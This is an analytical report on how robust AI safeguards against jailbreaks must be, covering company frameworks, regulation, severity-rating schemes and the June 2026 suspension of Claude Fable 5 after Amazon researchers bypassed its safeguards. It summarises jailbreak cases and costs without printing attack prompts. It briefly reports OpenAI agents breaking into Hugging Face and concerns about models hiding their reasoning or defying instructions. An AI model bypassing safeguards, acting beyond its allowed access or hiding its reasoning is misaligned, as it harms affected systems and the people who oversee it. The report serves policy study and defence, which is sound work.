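The 2025 framework is least specific about the most dangerous models. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't contain such a standard. Its examples of safeguards and evidence are for the High level, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

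In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It paused some training and kept a significant number of research projects on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard.

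On September 3, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and confirmed the Critical rating in its *Safety overview* (2026). It had concluded that Astra's safeguards, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced cyber features, sufficiently minimised the risk. The 2025 text gives outsiders no criteria for checking that decision, though it may have been right, and the pauses suggest that OpenAI took the problem seriously.

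OpenAI has since described a stricter process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. The company now also writes safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It says these requirements slow its releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back.

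### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on safety cases. If a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company must argue that it has reduced the associated risks to an acceptable level before making the model generally available. An internal governance body then decides whether the argument is adequate. The framework does not define "acceptable" as a number of hours, a cost or a success rate.

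xAI did choose a number. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set a limit for deployment under which a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries.

A limit of this kind is clear, but it may not provide much protection. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker would probably get an answer within 14 attempts. Grok 4.5 also did worst of the four models that FAR.AI compared. A published number is therefore evidence of strong safeguards only if it measures something that attackers would find difficult.

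### How specific the policies are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed the policies of twelve companies. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

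Their ideal policy would require a developer to show in advance that its safeguards are sufficient. It would define the greatest risk the company is willing to accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and pair a measure of danger with a measure of control. For jailbreaks, the rule might be that if a model gives novices significant help with biological weapons, its safeguards must be strong enough that skilled red-teamers need at least 500 hours (an illustrative figure) to find a universal jailbreak. The developer would have to justify the figure with a model of the risk, include a safety margin, and pause development or deployment if it could not reach the required level.

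The twelve policies were far from this ideal. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined tolerance for risk, a company can't show that its required level of robustness is the right one. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards when necessary, instead of specifying them beforehand.

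Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, which suggests that companies could improve considerably by copying one another. But it would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part most relevant to robustness, where some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

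These scores measure what companies have written down, so a developer with excellent classifiers and a vague policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its policy promises, that they checked whether commitments were present without assessing their quality, and that scoring involves judgment. The low scores also partly reflect the comparison with industries that have managed risk for decades. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that scored 34%, so that figure does not apply to its current one.

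The researchers also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation. This is harder to notice when the original commitment was vague. A company that requires "robust" safeguards can lower its expectations without changing its written policy, whereas readers can see when a requirement is cut from 500 hours to 100.

### FAR.AI's floor

FAR.AI instead defines a minimum that applies to every frontier model. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026, covers the same five domains as the leaderboard. A model has to withstand a designated set of common jailbreak techniques and combinations of them. In FAR.AI's wording, "no known or readily discoverable instance" of these jailbreaks should reliably get operational help from the model.

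FAR.AI bases this requirement on what defenders can already do. Several developers stop such attacks with publicly described defences, so any other frontier developer should be able to do the same. This approach doesn't require estimating how many terrorists there are or how much a model would help them. The requirement is also affordable, since competitors already meet it.

For the same reason, FAR.AI calls the Standard only a floor. It leaves out many jailbreak methods, including those that adapt to a particular model's responses, and it covers only some kinds of harm. FAR.AI considers it much harder to determine how much robustness is needed to prevent misuse, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. Doing so would require detailed models of the risk and much more stringent tests. Passing is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe to release, though a developer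 whose model fails has neglected defences that others already use.

The Standard does not define "reliably", so it is unclear whether a model would meet it if a jailbreak method worked on 70% of the requests in a domain. Such a method would fall just short of the leaderboard's cutoff for a universal jailbreak, but an attacker might still find it very useful.

FAR.AI plans to update the Standard as attackers and defenders improve and as more capable models bring new risks. But a minimum based on current practice could rise too slowly. If models' capabilities became ten times as dangerous while every developer's defences stayed the same, a developer could still argue that it met the industry's best practice. The Standard is most useful for identifying developers who lag behind.

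AISI's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards describe a process instead of setting a minimum level of robustness. The developer first states what the safeguards have to achieve and against which attackers. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion. A developer could follow these steps and still set itself an easy target, but if it publishes the target before testing, it can't quietly change it to fit the results.

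### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them adversarially and reduce the risks they find. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

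The Code addresses jailbreaks directly by requiring signatories to make their safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin for errors in their assessment and for the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a robustness margin, but developers choose the margin's size, subject to the AI Office's supervision, so a company could argue for a factor of two or a factor of 100.

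Developers have begun to write separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The framework includes a section on how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, with tiers for cyber attacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI still bases those decisions on its Preparedness Framework.

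California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law does not set a required level of robustness.

This arrangement could discourage companies from making precise promises, unless the law also requires them to give a number. If a developer commits to safeguards that resist jailbreaking for 500 hours and testers succeed in 300, a court could fairly easily establish that the developer broke its promise. It is much harder to prove that a developer failed to provide "appropriate" safeguards, so the vaguer promise is legally safer.

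ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The state's attorney general said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegations, as reported, concern how OpenAI controls its own agents, so the case may do little to clarify how well a model must resist jailbreaks by outsiders.

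Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. They get access to some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems.

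Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. For jailbreaks, the more important limit is that the first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and the published plans don't include measuring how long an outside attacker would need to break a released model.

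## What did the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 show about acting on a single jailbreak?

None of these policies or laws sets out when a government should take a model off the market because someone has jailbroken it. The US government faced that decision without published criteria in June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched.

### From the launch to the suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. No tester found a universal jailbreak. At launch, Anthropic warned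 that narrow jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), citing Anthropic's model card, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, agentic tasks within days. Anthropic did not count this as a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic believed the government had seen only one potential jailbreak.

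At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the US had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

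Export controls were poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner, but the directive as written would have let Americans keep access. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users had less need for a jailbreak because their model already had fewer safeguards.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The government's case is known mainly from other people's accounts. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that a US official confirmed the directive. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Both claims rest on Anthropic's word, and officials may have known more than they told the company.

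CNAS also says the department issued the directive after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic does not mention such a request in its statement and calls the episode a misunderstanding. If CNAS is right, the government was objecting partly to how the company responded, and its demand was more reasonable than Anthropic made it sound. Developers can promise to act quickly when a credible company reports a jailbreak, even though they can't promise a model without any.

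Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. On June 12, it said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. By June 30, it also had evidence that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had all found them. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

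This is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers got from the model, but weaker evidence of what they could have got. Weaker models can also find simple flaws, so comparing models on them can't show whether the bypass would also have unlocked Fable 5's ability to find difficult ones. A better test would apply the bypass to problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 still refused to help with those, the bypass would be close to harmless. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

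Anthropic's description of the incident also changed somewhat. Its first statement mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its later statement also mentioned the exploit code, but still described everything the bypass had unlocked as routine defensive work. However, Anthropic's detailed list of cyber uses, published in July, put exploit development in the high-risk group that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. Defenders do write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, and one that Haiku can produce is a mild example. Still, the bypass seems to have unlocked slightly more of what the classifiers are supposed to block than Anthropic's description implies.

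### How the models came back

Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence. Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations. Since Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, officials must have considered who would use the model as well as how hard it was to jailbreak. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

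Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The company's summary of their opinion includes no figures, so it does not show how long the safeguards would hold against a skilled attacker.

The opinion is still awkward for the government because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. If CAISI's researchers thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the department suspended a model that its own experts considered well protected. Anthropic says government testers also worked on the safeguards before the launch, so the department could have asked them about the Amazon report before acting. Neither Anthropic nor CNAS says whether the department did.

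*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an independent test by FAR.AI in July, in which none of the attacks was a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. But the model had its new classifier by then, so the test can't establish how strong the safeguards were in June.

Anthropic promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with government testers, and notify officials promptly of significant jailbreaks. It also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them independently. If this arrangement had already been in place, CAISI might have been able to check Amazon's finding in days, before the department had to choose between doing nothing and suspending the model.

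### Which jailbreaks should count?

Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the government would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models if it applied the same standard to every company.

The evidence supports that prediction, at least if the standard is that a model must resist every bypass. By December 2025, AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they had attacked. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 when the government suspended it, but Amazon's researchers had got past some of its safeguards, and Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If Anthropic was right, no current model would meet the standard. A government that enforced it would also have to withdraw the weaker models that could do everything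 Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers.

Under two other possible standards, the government would act only on universal jailbreaks, or only on jailbreaks that give attackers real uplift over other available tools. The table shows how all three standards would apply to Amazon's finding and to the universal cyber jailbreak that AISI found in GPT-5.5 two months earlier.

| Standard | Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 |
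|---|---|---|
| A model must resist every bypass | Fails | Fails |
| A model must resist universal jailbreaks | Passes | Fails |
| A model must resist jailbreaks that give real uplift | Passes, on Anthropic's evidence | Depends on what other tools could do at the time |

GPT-5.5 therefore did worse than Fable 5 on universality and no better on any other standard that can be applied to both. AISI needed only six hours to jailbreak it. Yet CNAS describes the June directive as the first of its kind, which implies that the US government did not impose export controls on GPT-5.5.

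There may be reasons to treat the two models differently. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's report, although AISI could not confirm that the final version worked. Fable 5 also shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials may have reasoned that a minor bypass of such a model's safeguards could be an early sign of a serious one. That worry is sensible, but officials should have raised it before the launch because it comes from the model's capability.

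Acting only on universal jailbreaks would be more consistent, but it would ignore narrow jailbreaks that can do great damage. One exploit for software that millions of companies use could be enough for a major attack, even if the jailbreak that produced it works for nothing else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who call the Amazon finding an "alleged" narrow jailbreak, warn that more limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous. They add that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

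The uplift standard comes closest to measuring harm. Its weakness is that finding out what a jailbreak adds takes time and access to several models. In June, the only detailed comparison came from the company whose product was under suspicion.

Anthropic also said, more broadly, that its layers of defence made the risks from Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market. A developer could meet that standard despite a serious jailbreak if its competitors' models were equally dangerous, so the standard would protect the public only if the existing level of risk was acceptable.

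### How much one jailbreak reveals

If nearly every model has narrow jailbreaks, finding one says little about how strong a particular model's safeguards are. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a new model's safeguards are strong or weak. Suppose also that someone will find a narrow jailbreak in the first week with a probability of 90% if the safeguards are strong and 99% if they are weak. When somebody does find one, the probability that the safeguards are weak becomes

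0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52%.

The official has learned almost nothing. The official would learn far more from the discovery of a universal jailbreak. If the chance of finding one in the first week is 1% with strong safeguards and 30% with weak ones, finding one then would raise the probability that the safeguards are weak from 50% to about 97%.

Weak evidence can still justify a temporary suspension if the possible damage is large enough. Let *p* be the probability that the reported bypass enables serious attacks, *L* the damage those attacks would cause per day, and *C* the daily cost of withdrawing the model. If withdrawal would prevent the damage, it is worthwhile when

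*p* > *C* / *L*.

If, to use invented numbers, withdrawal costs $20 million a day and serious attacks would cause $1 billion of damage a day, a 2% chance of such attacks is enough to justify withdrawal. This is why an official warned by a credible company about the model with the strongest known hacking abilities might have acted before all the facts were in.

The same reasoning makes a long suspension harder to defend. Once testers found that much weaker models could reproduce Amazon's results, *p* should have fallen sharply, unless officials had other evidence or suspected that the bypass would work on harder problems. The controls lasted 18 days, and some of that time went into building and checking the new classifier, but Anthropic had already reported on June 12 that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

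Withdrawing a model also takes away the protection it provides. The directive cut off the organisations that were using Mythos 5 for cyber defence, and those that got it back on June 26 had been without it for two weeks. If they would have found and fixed serious flaws with it in that time, the suspension left those flaws open for longer. An official who considers only the attacks that a withdrawal might prevent will therefore withdraw models too readily.

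Less disruptive measures could have achieved much of the benefit. CNAS lists several, including patching the jailbreak, making wider corrections to the safeguards, and limiting access to users with verified identities. The most drastic option it lists is cutting off public access completely. If a jailbreak gives more people new attack tools, the government can also help likely targets improve their defences.

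Another option was to send all cybersecurity requests made to Fable 5 to an older model until the investigation ended. Anthropic was already doing this with almost all biology questions. Security workers would have lost the new model's help, but most other users could have kept it. This would have been less safe than a complete suspension, because a determined attacker might have disguised a cyber request as something else. But it would have been enough if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic said.

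CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for such cases. The agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations of it, and test it on other companies' models before recommending a response. In June, trying variations would have shown whether the bypass could reach more dangerous capabilities, and testing other models would have independently checked Anthropic's main defence. The agencies would also meet developers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead, so that officials would know how alarming a new jailbreak was by current standards.

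### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic responded to the dispute by working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It published an early version of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

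A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information he already has. The top score of 4 is for results at the level of a domain expert, or for help that significantly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- **Breadth of capability gain** is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
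- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the jailbreak to a working attack, once the attacker knows the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak that gives an expert hacker valuable help but works only for someone very good at steering language models would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain. If only a few of the model's answers are correct and an attacker needs expertise to recognise them, he is still supplying much of the judgment the model was supposed to provide.

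The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. The highest totals fall into the critical band, according to SecurityBrief UK, a trade publication. Adding the scores is consistent with the report's formula for expected harm, which multiplies its terms, if each point multiplies the danger by the same amount. For example, if each point made a jailbreak three times as serious, two extra points would make it nine times as serious.

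Because the scores are added rather than multiplied, a jailbreak that provides no new capability could still get a high total from the other three axes if it is public, broad and easy to use. To avoid this, Anthropic stops scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Under this rule, the jailbreak in Anthropic's Log4Shell example counts as serious in December 2021 but as CJS-0 today. The model does the same thing in both cases, but every scanner can now detect the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the other three axes no longer matter.

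Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak produces a critical new vulnerability in widely used software or becomes much more dangerous when combined with another unfixed jailbreak. The first case addresses the main weakness of judging jailbreaks only by their universality.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would be rated CJS-0, the lowest rating, because Haiku could match its most worrying result and other models could match the rest. That rating would hardly be independent, since Anthropic drafted the scale just after the dispute and the special rule incorporates the argument it had made against the government. The rule is still reasonable, because attackers have little reason to use a jailbreak that adds nothing to what they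 can already do.

It is harder to decide which abilities count as already available to attackers. FAR.AI estimated that it cost about $58 to find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. If a jailbroken Grok's abilities count as available, a jailbreak that brings Fable 5 only up to Grok's level adds very little and could score zero. That score accurately measures what the additional jailbreak contributes, but it also lets one developer's weak safeguards lower the severity scores of everyone else's failures.

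### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's proposal, though the publication found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The framework also covers only cyber jailbreaks.

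It has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope describe how serious a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how likely attackers are to find and use it. Assessors add the scores for severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating, so a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools can't get a high rating just because it is easy to find and use.

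Capability gain is measured against illegal services as well as public tools. If a jailbroken model helps someone flood a website with traffic until it fails, the gain may be zero, because criminals already sell such attacks. The score rises if the model can produce a better attack than the ones for sale, and it is highest when the jailbroken model is about as good at cyber attacks as a model without safeguards.

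A jailbreak scores zero for ease of deployment if an expert has to keep guiding the model, and three if a novice can use it with little effort to carry out an automated attack. It scores zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes a lot of computing power, special access or specialised equipment, and three if anyone can look it up.

Even when a jailbreak scores zero, the Forum expects developers to deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. The comparison with existing tools also changes over time, so a score given in 2026 may not mean the same thing in 2028.

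CNAS had proposed a similar assessment in June, while Fable 5 was still suspended. The table compares the three schemes.

| Question | CNAS | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the jailbreak unlocks? | Unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| For how many tasks does it work? | Universality | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How hard is it to turn into an attack? | No separate axis | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
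| How easily can others get it? | Diffusion | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Does it keep working through long tasks? | Depth | No separate axis | No separate axis |

Neither of the two industry schemes has a separate measure for long tasks, which is a gap. A serious cyber attack can take hundreds of exchanges with a model, and AISI's most worrying jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol kept working throughout. The schemes account for some of this indirectly. For instance, a jailbreak can get the Forum's top score for deployment only if it leads to an automated attack. But an assessor could give two jailbreaks the same rating even though one fails after five exchanges and the other lasts for 500.

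The framework is not ready for use in decisions like the one in June. Kumari reports that the Forum plans to test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until December 21. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

### What a rating can say about readiness for release

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares these schemes with the severity scores that security teams use for software flaws, the best known of which is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber argues that when a security problem can never be fully solved, organisations need a standard way to discuss severity so that they can decide what to fix first. Jailbreaks fit this description well. With a common rating, Anthropic and the Commerce Department could have focused their disagreement on whether the capability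 gain was really zero, which testers can investigate.

A rating describes one known jailbreak and not how many others remain, so deciding whether to release a model requires other information. Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours on one model and find ten jailbreaks, all rated low, while other testers spend ten hours on a second model and find none. The first model has much stronger evidence behind it, even though testers found more jailbreaks in it. By the rule of three, the lower bound on the average time to find a serious jailbreak is 100 times as high for the first model as for the second.

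Ratings become useful for release decisions when a developer combines them with a measure of search effort. For example, a developer could promise to release a model only if skilled testers find no jailbreak rated high or critical in 3,000 hours. Finding none would suggest that such jailbreaks take more than about 1,000 hours to find on average. A minor bypass like Amazon's would not count as a failure. The developer would have to choose the severity level and the number of hours before testing begins. Otherwise it could decide after seeing the results that an embarrassing jailbreak was only of medium severity.

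The overall rating is the wrong one to use for a release decision. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that hired testers find before release and keep confidential scores zero for discoverability, but the same jailbreak gets the full score if someone finds it after launch and publishes it. A developer that relied on the overall rating could therefore release a model with a jailbreak that becomes critical as soon as it is public. It would be safer to look only at what the jailbreak unlocks and how many tasks it works for. The Forum makes this fairly easy by separating severity from likelihood.

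A low rating also doesn't prove that the safeguards are good. A weak model might have no protection and still get zeros for capability gain, because attackers can do just as well with other tools. If the next version is much more capable but has the same safeguards, the same jailbreak could become critical. A developer therefore has to repeat the assessment for each more capable model, including for old jailbreaks it left unfixed because they seemed harmless.

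Who does the scoring also matters. To judge capability gain properly, an assessor has to compare the jailbroken model with its unguarded version and with competing models. The developer is usually best placed to do that, but it also has the most to lose from a high score. CNAS's proposal would give the work to government agencies, which would need staff, access to the models and the ability to work fast enough to be useful in the first few days after a report.

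Biology would need its own scale. A tester can run exploit code in an isolated computer to see whether it works, then check whether a weaker model can write the same code. Nobody can safely test a plan for a biological weapon that way, so ratings of capability gain would depend much more on expert judgment. The cyber ratings therefore don't apply to the biological safeguards, which Anthropic made very strict when it launched Fable 5.

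Finally, someone has to decide what action each level should trigger. Anthropic plans to use its scale to decide how urgently it responds, and promises immediate preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks. But Anthropic names no level at which a developer should delay a release or a government should withdraw a model, and neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari reports one in the Forum's framework. Anthropic and the Commerce Department could therefore have agreed on the rating of the Amazon bypass and still disagreed about whether to suspend Fable 5.

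## Who holds that far more robustness is needed, and who disagrees?

Many researchers think today's safeguards are too weak for the models they protect, but hardly any say how much stronger they should be. The closest anyone has come to giving a number is Johannes Heidecke's remark in June 2025 that even one miss in 100,000 would not be good enough. Most people who share his worry ask for better testing, reporting or access rules rather than a fixed margin.

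### Who wants stronger safeguards

Gleave (2024), FAR.AI's chief executive, said in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that adversarial training (training a model on attacks against it) had to become orders of magnitude more efficient to be a viable defence. He was referring to how much computing the defence takes, not to when a company may release a model. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that safeguards "are not robust" and that the stakes rise with every release, but they asked for a better way to report jailbreaks. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard calls for weak developers to catch up with strong ones, not for every developer to become ten times better.

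Other specialists in attacks on AI are just as worried. In December 2025, Davies said the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries, and he expected attacks to become more complex. Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon professor who runs the security company Gray Swan AI, told the New York Times in May 2026 that determined people can get past guardrails, sometimes without much effort, as The Spokesman-Review reported. Barak also counts robustness among the problems that have persisted as models improve. None of the three proposed a threshold for release.

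The strongest position on record in biology may be that of a developer, Anthropic, which blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5 at launch because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. But Anthropic released the model with this very wide classifier margin instead of delaying it, so its decision doesn't support the claim that release should wait for far more robustness.

Some employees of the leading companies would go further. In November 2026, Business Standard, citing Axios, reported that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their most capable internal models could be released safely (*AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*). Much of their concern was about models that hide their reasoning or act against instructions, which better resistance to jailbreaks would not fix. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that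 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter over the summer calling for control over the pace of AI development.

### Who objects

The best-organised objections came from cyber defenders after the US government restricted Fable 5. On June 14, 2026, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, sent an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. The signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories.

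Defense One (2026) reported that the signatories wanted the government to lift the restrictions, write AI rules through a democratic process and give companies time to fix problems. They did not ask for weaker safeguards, and they remarked that Fable 5's protections had been strict enough to amuse the security community on launch day.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department, objects to the safeguards themselves. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on the day of the open letter, she wrote that developers could not meaningfully fix the reported behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. She had read the research behind the directive because Anthropic had asked for her opinion of it. After Fable 5 returned with an extra classifier, she complained in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're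 Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the model had become worse for defence, as she had predicted. She would still keep some guardrails, but drop those most likely to obstruct defenders.

Others doubt that guardrails can prevent misuse. Eric Rescorla (2026), a specialist in internet security, concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. In IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?*, Jeff Crume, an engineer at the company, calls safeguards a losing battle that is still worth fighting. Someone who thinks safeguards will always fail could conclude either that a strict standard is pointless or that the most dangerous models should stay private.

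Anthropic falls between the two camps. It suspects that no company can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and aims to make universal ones very difficult to find. But it also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

### Some harms cannot be undone

The best reason to want much more protection than current evidence strictly requires is that some harms can't be undone. After an ordinary computer crime, the victim can restore a backup and the developer can close the jailbreak, but nobody can reverse a pandemic, so developers should find out whether their safeguards are good enough before one happens. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a version of this argument for chemical and biological attacks.

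The argument for far more robustness depends on how likely a jailbroken model is to make the difference between a failed attack and a successful one, as well as on the size of the possible disaster. Suppose a biological attack would kill a million people, and releasing a model adds a one in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year. The model then causes 100 expected deaths a year, and safeguards that cut the risk tenfold prevent 90 of them. If the added chance is one in 100 million, the same safeguards save about one life every 110 years.

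Some evidence suggests that people would try to jailbreak AI systems to cause serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic points to a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies, which found that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes. States are less convincing examples because they can employ their own scientists and may be able to steal a model instead of jailbreaking it.

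It is much less certain whether those people would succeed, and expert opinion has changed quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a December 2024 review by researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere, which concluded that current models posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025, OpenAI expected its models to reach its "high risk" level soon. A month later, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. These assessments suggest that a reassuring one may be out of date within months. They don't establish a sudden jump in danger, because they used different methods and the later laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit.

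A good reply is that irreversible harm justifies more protection overall, but not necessarily more resistance to jailbreaks. An attacker still has to obtain materials and make them work, and society may be able to stop the attack more cheaply at those stages. A developer that accepted no chance of catastrophe could also never release a capable model, which would delay any medicines the model might have helped to find. The argument from irreversible harm is therefore strongest for a narrow set of biological capabilities, and weaker for most cyber attacks, because people can usually repair the damage.

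### Automation makes attacks cheaper

A safeguard that is strong enough today may not be next year. Suppose that, based on a risk estimate, finding a jailbreak should cost at least $10,000, and it actually costs $100,000. That tenfold margin will be gone in 20 months if automation halves the cost every six months, or in ten months if it halves the cost every three. A developer that expects the cost to fall should therefore start with more robustness than it needs on launch day.

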